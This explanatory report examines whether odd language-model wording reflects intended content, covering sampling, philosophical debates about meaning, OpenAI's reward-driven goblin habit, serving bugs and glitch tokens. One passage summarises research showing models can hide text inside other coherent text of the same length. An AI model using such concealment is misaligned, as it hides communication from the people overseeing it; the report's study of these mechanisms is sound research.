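# Do unusual language-model outputs express intended content, and can follow-up questions test it?

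## What are we asking when we ask whether a model meant an odd phrase?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their replies occasionally contain unusual output, which in this report means wording that is improbable in its context or at odds with ordinary use, yet seems meaningful. Examples include an unexpected metaphor, an invented word or a cryptic line of verse. People who see such output often ask whether the model meant it. That question has several interpretations with different answers, all of which depend on how a model produces each word from the conversation so far.

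### How a model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It processes the whole conversation so far, including its own output, as a sequence of tokens that passes through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a set of numbers for each token, which researchers call activations.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the last steps. The network condenses the context into one list of a few thousand numbers, *h*. Every token *v* in the vocabulary has a list of its own, *u<sub>v</sub>*, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, *z<sub>v</sub>*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

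$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},\qquad z_v=\langle h,u_v\rangle$$

At this point the model has produced only a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate step, sampling, then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities.

In an invented example, simplified to four possible next tokens, the text so far is "The old house was full of" and the model gives "memories" a probability of 50%, "dust" 30%, "light" 18% and "arithmetic" 2%. The software lays the four tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, so "arithmetic" occupies the stretch from 0.98 to 1. It then generates a random number. If the number is 0.37, the next word is "memories", and if it is 0.991, the next word is "arithmetic". Aboulalaâ stresses that the random number carries no information about language; the model determines only the lengths along the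 line.

Once "arithmetic" is in the context, the model computes its next probabilities from a text that includes the word. A likely continuation might be "five children, two beds, one lamp". The finished line reads like a deliberate conceit, although the model produced "arithmetic" by a one-in-fifty chance and then continued in a way that fit it.

Operators can change the probabilities before a token is drawn. The temperature setting divides every score by a chosen number. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the probability of "arithmetic" to about 0.1%, and a temperature of 1.5 raises it to 5%. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, "arithmetic" could never appear, because the other three words cover 98%.

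Without such a cut-off, long texts routinely contain rare words. If implausible tokens held 3% of the probability at each step, an illustrative figure from Aboulalaâ, a 500-token text would contain about fifteen of them. Human writers also choose unlikely words. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran fiction, encyclopedia articles and news reports through five open models and found that 8–18% of the tokens people had chosen fell outside common cut-offs, with content words over-represented among them. So a word's low probability doesn't indicate whether it is empty or profound.

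Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before their final answer. The model samples the trace one token at a time, as it does the answer, and anyone with access can read it. The network's internal activations are numbers that take special tools to interpret. The name "chain of thought" can obscure this difference. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference to separate explicit planning, which appears in a model's output, from implicit planning, which exists only in its activations. Because a trace is also output, an odd phrase in it raises the same problem as an odd phrase in an answer.

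### Sentence, representation, communication

"The old house was full of arithmetic" has a meaning in English that anyone who knows the language can work out from the words and grammar. They would get the same result if a poet had written the line. Philosophers disagree about whether words have even this kind of meaning when there is no speaker who means something by them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they don't, while *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds plausible theories on which they do.

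A separate question is what the model represented as it wrote. Represented content is information in the activations that an investigator can identify independently of the words that follow. "Information" here has the thin sense in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature, to use the examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Researchers often look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given feature off the activations. For the invented sentence, they would want to know whether the activations carried any information about counting or shortage before the model sampled "arithmetic".

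To communicate something, a speaker must also intend an audience to grasp it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such intentions as fairly determinate, stable over time and coherent with the agent's other beliefs and aims. It doubts that language models have them, because different prompts can lead the same model to take contradictory positions in different sessions. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) distinguishes between language that arises from an internal representation of meaning and language that serves a goal, and credits models with the first.

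The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Sampling can by chance produce a sentence that has a clear meaning in English, even though nothing in the activations corresponded to that meaning beforehand. A model can also represent something that shapes its wording without aiming to communicate it.

### A working sense of "intended"

Experiments can address whether a model's phrase expresses intended content, which takes more than producing a sentence but less than a full communicative act. Intended content here means content that the model represented before it produced the wording, that helped cause the wording, and that would have led to different words if it had been different. This definition makes no claim about whether the model is conscious or wants to be understood.

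The requirement that the content come first excludes cases like the game of twenty questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot that agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it need not have chosen a particular object at the start. People find this hard to accept. Teachers in the workshops that *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) reports kept asking how the model picks its object at the beginning, even after they had watched the same exchange lead to different objects.

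Some things do seem settled early, however. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled fifty replies to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". A chat-trained model's replies clustered on far fewer topics than those of the same model before chat training. When the researchers began the reply with a different topic ("Haggis is"), the chat-trained model became less certain about the tokens that followed. They interpret this as evidence that the model had committed to a topic before the first word. The two results are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it, since a strong standing preference for one food would also produce clustering, and any opening the model rates as unlikely might make its predictions less certain. The study also used older open models, well behind the current frontier.

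Rhyme is a clearer example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found a component of the activations that corresponded to "rabbit". When they suppressed it, the model ended far more often on another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its last word. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence came from a handful of examples in one closed model. Their own simpler interventions shifted the rhyme in 23 open models.

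*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why the definition needs its causal clause. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then swapped in activations from a run with a different target rhyme. At the line break, the swap redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, because they relied on the activations at the end of the first line's last word instead. Probes could therefore read information at the line break that those two models barely used to produce the rhyme. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), go further and say that a system must use information in order to represent anything at all.

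Intended content must be identifiable apart from the word that expresses it. Every sampled word gets its probability from some activations, so if any cause counted, every word would express intended content and the term would be useless. For example, the content behind "arithmetic" could be a representation of scarcity that would also have made "rationing" or "subtraction" more likely, but not a bare tendency to print "arithmetic".

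### Five explanations for one word

The newsletter essay *Shells on the Beach* (2026) collects unexpected words from long conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, at a temperature its author measured as 1.0. In one French exchange, the model used "corset" to describe the constraints of its training, where she would have expected "barrières", "limites" or "contraintes". A corset shapes a body as well as pressing on it, and she takes this extra meaning as a hint that the word may be a signal from a richer region of the model's representations. She also concedes that rare tokens may be "statistical outliers", and that "corset" may simply have appeared near talk of constraint in the training data. The essay doesn't report rerunning the conversation or examining activations, so it illustrates the first interpretation but does not test it.

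There are at least five ways to account for such a word. The model may have represented something like a constraint that shapes what it confines, and that content raised the odds of "corset". Training may have left it with a habit of using the word, or garment metaphors generally, whatever the subject. Sampling may have picked a low-probability word, as with "arithmetic". The settings or the software that serves the model may have been at fault. Temperature alone can cause such failures; *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that six of thirteen models collapsed between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3, producing text that ran to the length limit or never reached an answer. Lastly, the significance may come from the reader. The essay's author gives an example from her own writing. She had used "relief" in its French, topographical sense, noticed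 afterwards that English readers would also hear comfort in it, and let it stand. This last explanation is compatible with any of the other four, which account for where the word came from rather than where its significance came from.

Three procedures can inform the choice. In resampling, the investigator generates many continuations from the text just before the phrase. In replacement, they swap the phrase for a plain one and let the model continue. In questioning, they ask the model about the phrase. Questioning is more useful when they also ask a fresh instance, which is a new conversation with the same model that includes only the text under test and not what led to it.

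| Explanation | If the text is sampled again | If a plain phrase replaces it | If someone asks the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed content | The idea returns, often in other words ("girdle", "splint"), and fades when the context behind it changes | Later text still leans towards the idea | An account that would differ had the earlier content differed, and may beat a fresh instance's guess |
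| Learned habit | The same word returns, in unrelated conversations too | Little changes, though the word may crop up again later | A fluent reason, tailored to each context |
| Sampling accident | The word returns only as often as its probability dictates; other draws lack its overtones | Later text follows whatever word now stands there | A fluent reason that varies from one asking to the next |
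| Technical fault | Oddities persist until someone corrects the setting or the software | Fresh oddities appear elsewhere | Anything from nonsense to a smooth rationalisation |
| Reader's meaning | Readers find as much depth in other draws | Later text does not depend on the meaning readers saw | An answer that follows the hint in the question |

Some of these predictions overlap. Intended content and habit can both make a word recur, so the useful comparison is with other conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that used goblins in metaphors on many subjects after training had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors. A single "little goblin" could have passed for a choice suited to its sentence, but the recurrence revealed the habit. OpenAI contrasts this gradual spread with ordinary bugs, which tend to show up in a failing test and can be traced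 to one specific change.

Chance and content can also both contribute to an odd word. Suppose the drift of the French conversation had raised the probability of "corset" from one in ten thousand to one in fifty. The word would still be rare on resampling, so a reader who only counted how often it reappeared would call it an accident, even though it would hardly ever have appeared without that content. To detect the content's effect, an investigator has to remove the content, or the part of the conversation that gave rise to it, and count again.

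Replacing the word also leaves some doubt about what the model meant. Once "corset" is in the text, the model can build on it by mentioning laces and ribs in later sentences, which shows only what it represented after writing the word. Even if the theme survives the replacement, that may be because earlier sentences already spelled it out.

Questioning is the easiest of the three procedures but the weakest when used alone, because a model can give a persuasive reason for "corset" under any of the five explanations. That reason may be a confabulation, a fluent story made up afterward that does not depend on what it claims to describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, holds that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation, and that a genuine self-report must be one that would change if the internal state had been different.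 A second conversation cannot vary that state while keeping the words fixed, but it can show how good an explanation the same model writes for "corset" when it has seen only the sentence.

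## Can words have a meaning if no speaker intended one?

Some philosophers deny that "The old house was full of arithmetic" means anything if a language model wrote it. They hold that a sentence gets its meaning from a speaker's intentions, so a model without intentions produces strings that look like sentences but mean nothing. If they are right, asking what a model's odd phrase means is pointless, because readers supply all the meaning it seems to have.

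### The case that intentions are necessary

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. Their first premise is that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions. Their second is that language models don't have those intentions.

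Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. If her listeners' natural interpretation determined what "bat" meant, her sentence would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, and they conclude that her intention determined the meaning. They treat pronouns the same way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

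They add a more general argument, since many words are less ambiguous than "bat". Marks and sounds have meaning only by convention, and conventions vary. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it may be about a car. Something has to settle which conventions a speaker is following, and they think only her intentions can. They don't claim that intentions are enough. For example, Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to expect her listeners to work that out.

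These intentions need not be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita intends "bat" to mean the animal because her concept of that animal explains why she said the word.

They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions:

- Tokens often don't match units of meaning. The encoding of "bat" is also the same for the animal and the equipment.
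- The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates which kind of data they stand for.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs a model has would be about which tokens occur together.
- A person choosing between phrasings chooses between ways of expressing the same thought, whereas sampling can lead a model to contradictory answers to the same question.

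On this view, model outputs have only what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. If an ant's trail happened to spell the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it as though a competent speaker had written it, while knowing that nobody had. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people read chatbot outputs in the same way, and that the pretence is useful because it often leads to true beliefs.

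Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about encoding is the weakest of their reasons, because it holds only at the model's input. As the layers process a sentence, the activations for "bat" come to depend on the words around it. The "rabbit" representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a problem for the second premise, because its effect on the line looks like the kind of connection between representation and behaviour that an implicit intention requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the model represented only a word and its statistical relations to other words, not an animal. The second premise therefore depends on whether a representation learned from text can be about anything other than text.

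### The case that words can do without them

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe the dispute as being over which of three claims to reject, since they cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think chatbots do have communicative intentions, and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires such intentions. They claim that when Claude produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they set aside whether Claude itself means it.

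The main evidence offered that words can have a meaning no speaker intended comes from human mistakes. A quiz contestant who knows that cats belong to the family Felidae says by accident, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to say "rats", but she has said something false, and she loses the point. According to psychologists, the concept a speaker wants to express activates several related words, and the speaker occasionally retrieves the wrong one. If intentions determined which word someone had uttered, slips like this could not happen.

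Stone and Stojnić hold that a word's identity depends on its history. "Racket" meaning sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise began as an imitation of a sound. Which of the two a speaker utters depends on which stored item her mind selected. Stone and Stojnić argue that models also acquire words from people who used them meaningfully, and they cite evidence that models' activations distinguish fine-grained word senses. On their view, a word that a model produces therefore has its conventional meaning, just as a chess program's outputs count as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

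This account also explains Sita's mistake. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false about a piece of sports equipment, whether or not selecting it amounts to an intention. The quiz contestant is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, because her word didn't match her intention and the word determined what she said. Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument about ordinary words.

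Pronouns are less clear. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse, not the speaker's intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", with no stress on "her". They report that people hear this as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. Readers who easily hear "her" as Thatcher will find the example less persuasive.

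A related argument that model output has meaning compares it to a photocopy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that a photocopied biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, even if a page fell into the machine by accident. The copy has derivative meaning, inherited from text that a person wrote. They argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning too, on two conditions. The individual words must trace back to human uses, and the process that combines them must be sensitive to whether the text it learned from was intelligible. A program that picked words at random in proportion to their frequency would meet only the first condition. Even if it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would count the result as a row of meaningful words, not as a sentence.

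Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the original meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. They therefore need some other reason to treat models differently.

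### Slips, new words and marks in the sand

All this applies to sentences like the one about Madrid, which have a conventional meaning. Unusual wording is harder because the reader is interested in a meaning that goes beyond convention. In an invented example, a model helping someone sort through a dead relative's computer files calls them "mournware". The word combines "mourn" with the ending of "software", but those parts don't determine whether it means files that people keep out of grief, programs that outlive their owner, or something else.

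The obvious way to find out what a person's words mean is to find out what the person meant by them. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of speaker meaning in 1957. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience's state of mind, partly through their recognising that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that current chatbots satisfy this condition. Training tunes chatbots towards responses that human raters would prefer, and such a response need not get a particular thought across to a particular user.

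Grice also described a kind of meaning that needs no speaker, as when smoke means fire. Lederman and Mahowald considered applying this to model output but couldn't say what the output would indicate. For an odd word, one candidate is content represented in the model that made the word more likely. "Mournware" might then indicate that the model was representing bereavement, without communicating anything about it.

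Donald Davidson gave intentions a larger role than convention. His central example in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) is Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she wants to say "a nice arrangement of epithets". Audiences understand her, and Davidson argues that her words, on that occasion, do mean a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listeners notice that their expectations about what her words will mean don't fit, and revise them for this speaker and occasion. Communication succeeds when they reach the interpretation she intended. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language has to be a fixed set of conventions that speakers learn in advance and then apply.

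Green (2001) replies that such a drastic conclusion is unnecessary. Davidson explains metaphor by distinguishing what words mean from what a speaker means by them, and Green thinks the same distinction explains malapropisms. When Mrs Malaprop says "a derangement of epitaphs", her words keep their usual meaning even though she means an arrangement of epithets.

Both accounts need Mrs Malaprop's intention to get from "derangement" to "arrangement", and for language models this shared requirement matters more than the disagreement. If a model wrote "derangement" in the same place, reading it as "arrangement" would need support from something in the model. For example, the model might have given "arrangement" a probability of 90%, with its activations already representing a list of epithets, before sampling happened to pick "derangement". This would resemble a human slip, and an investigator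 could distinguish it from a case in which "arrangement" had never been likely.

New words leave more room for meaning without intention. Stone and Stojnić discuss "bromance". They say that from its first use it referred to the actual friendships that prompted someone to coin it, not just to the inventor's idea of them, so later speakers could learn more about what it referred to. By the same reasoning, "mournware" could refer to the dead relative's files because the conversation about those files prompted it. This reasoning applies only when the circumstances are definite enough to fix a reference, and they are not when a model answers a request for "anything you like" with a cryptic line of verse. Stone and Stojnić also accept that when a model's processing goes wrong, what looks like a word in its output may not be one.

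Literary theorists have considered the extreme case in which chance produces an entire poem. Knapp and Michaels (1982), in *Against Theory*, imagine someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand and then sees a wave leave the next stanza. The walker might decide that the sea is alive and writes poetry, or that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels claim that in the second case the marks stop being words and only resemble them. They conclude that a text's meaning is the same thing as what its author intended, so nobody can first find the meaning and then ask about the intention. Pettersson suggests that they took their cue from another theorist, P. D. Juhl, who had discussed texts typed by a monkey or worn into rock by erosion.

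A language model resembles Knapp and Michaels's wave only in its random draws. The probabilities behind those draws come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, so a reader can agree with Knapp and Michaels about the wave without accepting that a model's sentences are accidents. The model becomes more like the wave as the temperature setting rises. At a high enough temperature, the draws approach random picks from the whole vocabulary, and the output is no more a sentence than the string from Lederman and Mahowald's frequency program.

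### A new name for an old revolutionary

Derivative meaning has difficulty explaining cases where a model seems to refer to something with a name it has just made up. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably no one had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name could not have inherited its reference from human text as a photocopied name does.

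In a second, stricter version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models can do this but leave systematic testing to others, so their argument is about what would follow if models can.

They consider whether human intentions could give the output meaning in some other way. People rate a model's answers during training, but models trained without these ratings probably produce new names just as well. The developers might have intended the output to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be strange if only the first team's model produced meaningful text. They argue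 that the user's intentions can't be essential either, because a randomly generated prompt could have led to the same story about Marion Starlight. They find the reader's intentions a more promising source of meaning, but this view doesn't easily explain why marks left by the wind are meaningless when readers can understand them equally well.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Knowing that someone wants coffee helps us predict what they will do in many situations, whereas supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts nothing that gravity doesn't predict better. If attributing an intention to refer to Robespierre similarly helps us predict how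 a model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight, an interpretationist should count that as evidence of the intention. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, but they don't claim that interpretationism is true.

Stone and Stojnić deny that the example requires any intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, misremembers Barras's life and gives the same description. They say the description is still about Robespierre. If they are right, the facts in the text can determine whom the name refers to, whatever the author was thinking.

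There is also reason to doubt that the model had settled on Robespierre. Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who survived the Revolution by decades. The model could have made a factual error about Robespierre, or it could have chosen each detail to fit the previous ones, like the chatbot in the game of twenty questions. Resampling could help distinguish these explanations. An investigator could stop the story just after the name and generate fifty continuations. If the model had already chosen Robespierre, most of them should describe him. Continuations about Marat, Danton and Napoleon would suggest that the name came to refer to someone only as the model wrote the description. Even consistent continuations could reflect a tendency to choose Robespierre each time, rather than a choice made before the description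 began.

### Coherent text under an unrelated constraint

People also infer intention from coherence. If a passage stays on its subject and its parts fit together, it seems reasonable to suppose that someone had a point to make. Norelli and Bronstein (2025) weaken this inference in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* by showing that a language model can produce a plausible, coherent passage even when every word choice has to satisfy a requirement unrelated to the passage's subject. A reader who learned that a passage was produced this way would find it hard to treat it as the model's sincere opinion.

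Norelli and Bronstein compare the effect to *La Disparition*, Georges Perec's novel written without the letter "e". Readers may wonder whether Perec meant a given sentence or just needed words that obeyed the rule. Norelli and Bronstein argue that the random draws of ordinary sampling impose a similar constraint. If so, it is unsurprising that a model can write sensibly around an arbitrary requirement, since it already does so whenever it generates text.

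Norelli and Bronstein's argument shows that coherence is weak evidence of intention, but not that intention is absent. Poets who write sonnets follow arbitrary rules and still mean what they write. In Norelli and Bronstein's demonstrations, a prompt still steered the subject and tone of the passage, even though the unrelated requirement determined the individual words. A passage can therefore reflect what a model represented about its topic even if a particular word in it does not. This matters for unusual output because readers often base their interpretation on one striking word.

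### What would count as evidence about "mournware"

An investigator would look for different evidence under each position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want evidence that the model produced "mournware" because of an internal representation of the files or of bereavement. They would also want evidence that the representation was of those things, and not just of the tokens that tend to appear near words for them. Readers might find the word moving or apt, but that would count only as ersatz meaning.

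Stone and Stojnić would first look at the conversation to see what prompted the word "mournware", whether its parts came from familiar English words, and whether later sentences used it consistently for the same files. A clear context, familiar parts and consistent use would support the claim that the word has a meaning, but would leave open whether the model meant anything by it.

Lederman and Mahowald would put more weight on behaviour in new situations. If the model applied "mournware" to a dead friend's unfinished game but not to a living person's old spreadsheets, an intention to name a certain kind of thing might explain this better than a habit of blending words. For a Gricean or a follower of Davidson, the audience would matter too. A speaker who wants to be understood will explain a new word, or avoid it, when she has reason to think her audience won't understand it. If a model used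 "mournware" just as readily with someone learning English, without explaining it, there would be little evidence that it aimed to be understood.

Knapp and Michaels would ask whether the output had an author. If not, they would say that there was nothing to interpret, and that neither consistent use nor a persuasive explanation from the model would turn the marks into a word.

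## What produces odd wording when no special content lies behind it?

Developers and researchers have traced several well-known cases of odd wording to a model's training, its vocabulary or the software that runs it. These cases illustrate learned habit and technical fault, two of the five explanations for "corset". The methods investigators used to find the causes also suggest what to check before interpreting a new phrase.

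### Goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the investigation to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common either word was.

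Mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with standing instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest. If the model had picked up the habit from an internet trend, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

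The playful instructions could explain part of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI examined answers from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses a score called the reward to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Since the answers compared were to the same task, the higher scores can't be merely the result of the words appearing in easier tasks. But answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their scores.

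This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also became more common without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one to the other. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which the reward encouraged answers that happened to contain goblins, the model wrote more of them, and some of its answers became examples for later training to imitate. The example data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. The transfer remains an inference, because some other part of training could have favoured creatures in both conditions, but the example data provide a plausible route for it.

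OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. This is good evidence that the habit had become part of the trained model and did not depend on the Nerdy instructions. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that discouraged mentioning goblins.

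Suppose a programmer asks why an app is slow and the model replies, "There's a little goblin in your cache settings." The sentence makes sense and may be correct. The model may well have represented a small, hidden fault before writing it, which would be intended content in the working sense. But "bug" or "snag" would have conveyed the same thing, and the reward history explains why the model wrote "goblin" instead. The odd word therefore adds no further content, and someone who asked what goblins symbolised for the model would be interpreting a word choice that came from the reward.

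The reward history explains why "goblin" became common, but it doesn't fully explain why the word appeared in a particular sentence. A model may use it more readily for small faults that seem mischievous than for large, obvious ones, in which case the word would still reflect something about the context. Testing this would require comparing how often "goblin" appears with each kind of fault. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about "frog" and concluded that most uses were legitimate.

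### Wrong tokens in good text

A fault in the software that runs a model can change the model's wording without changing the model itself. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. Gizmodo quoted a user who had seen responses begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense". ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* quoted output that included "keep the line as if AI in the room". Out of context, that line could look like a cryptic remark about being overheard.

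OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the nonsensical responses to a bug that an optimisation introduced in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the programs that do the arithmetic gave incorrect results, so the system chose "slightly wrong numbers" and produced sequences of words that made no sense.

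A slightly wrong token number can produce a completely wrong word, because the numbers are only labels and adjacent ones can belong to unrelated words. An error in the scores can also make an implausible word more likely to be chosen. If the errors continue, the model has to build on increasingly strange text, which would fit the description of responses that started well and then became incoherent.

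Rarer errors can put a single wrong word in otherwise good text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults of this kind that began in late August 2025. In the first, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in that context. A user asking a question in English might see the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

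The second fault could remove the most likely token. Before sampling, the system ranks the candidates so that top-p sampling can discard the unlikely ones. Claude's calculations run across several chips, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 40.04% and 40.01% are stored as the same number. When steps ranked different tokens first, the top token sometimes disappeared. Anthropic had worked around one version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

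If "memories" were lost as a candidate in the sentence about the old house, "dust" would have a probability of 60%, "light" 36% and "arithmetic" 4%. All three words fit the grammar, and "arithmetic", the strangest, would be twice as likely as before. A fault like this tends to produce second-choice words, which are harder to recognise as errors than Thai characters in an English answer.

Regenerating a reply would not reliably have exposed the fault either. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. A user who tried again and got a normal reply might reasonably have blamed chance. The third fault in Anthropic's report sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. One user could therefore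 get degraded replies throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing, and could easily mistake the recurring problem for a theme.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This recovery also makes a wrong word harder for readers to spot, just as the children, beds and lamp made "arithmetic" look deliberate.

### Words that models could not read

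Some strange replies occur because the model can't properly process a word in the prompt. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter a network. They grouped the tokens of OpenAI's older GPT models and looked for the token nearest the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it answered "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan".

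Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. They classed about 241 of these as "merely confused" (ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", for example) and about 133 as "truly weird". Such strings became known as glitch tokens.

GPT-3's replies to the unusual tokens included evasions, insults and vaguely menacing remarks. Asked to repeat "petertodd", it spelled out, letter by letter, "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" A single reply like this is weak evidence of a state of mind. Rumbelow and Watkins found that a request to repeat "guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, and someone who had seen only the first reply might have built an interpretation on it. Rumbelow and Watkins collected their examples from several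 wordings of the request and several attempts, and people tend to remember the striking ones.

Odd wording can come from the way developers build a model's vocabulary. They usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model, using a different and smaller collection of text. A username that is common in that collection can get its own token but barely appear in the text that trains the model. In many models, the embedding of such a rare token, the list of numbers that represents it, gets little useful training. When someone later types the username, the model has to continue from numbers it never learned to use.

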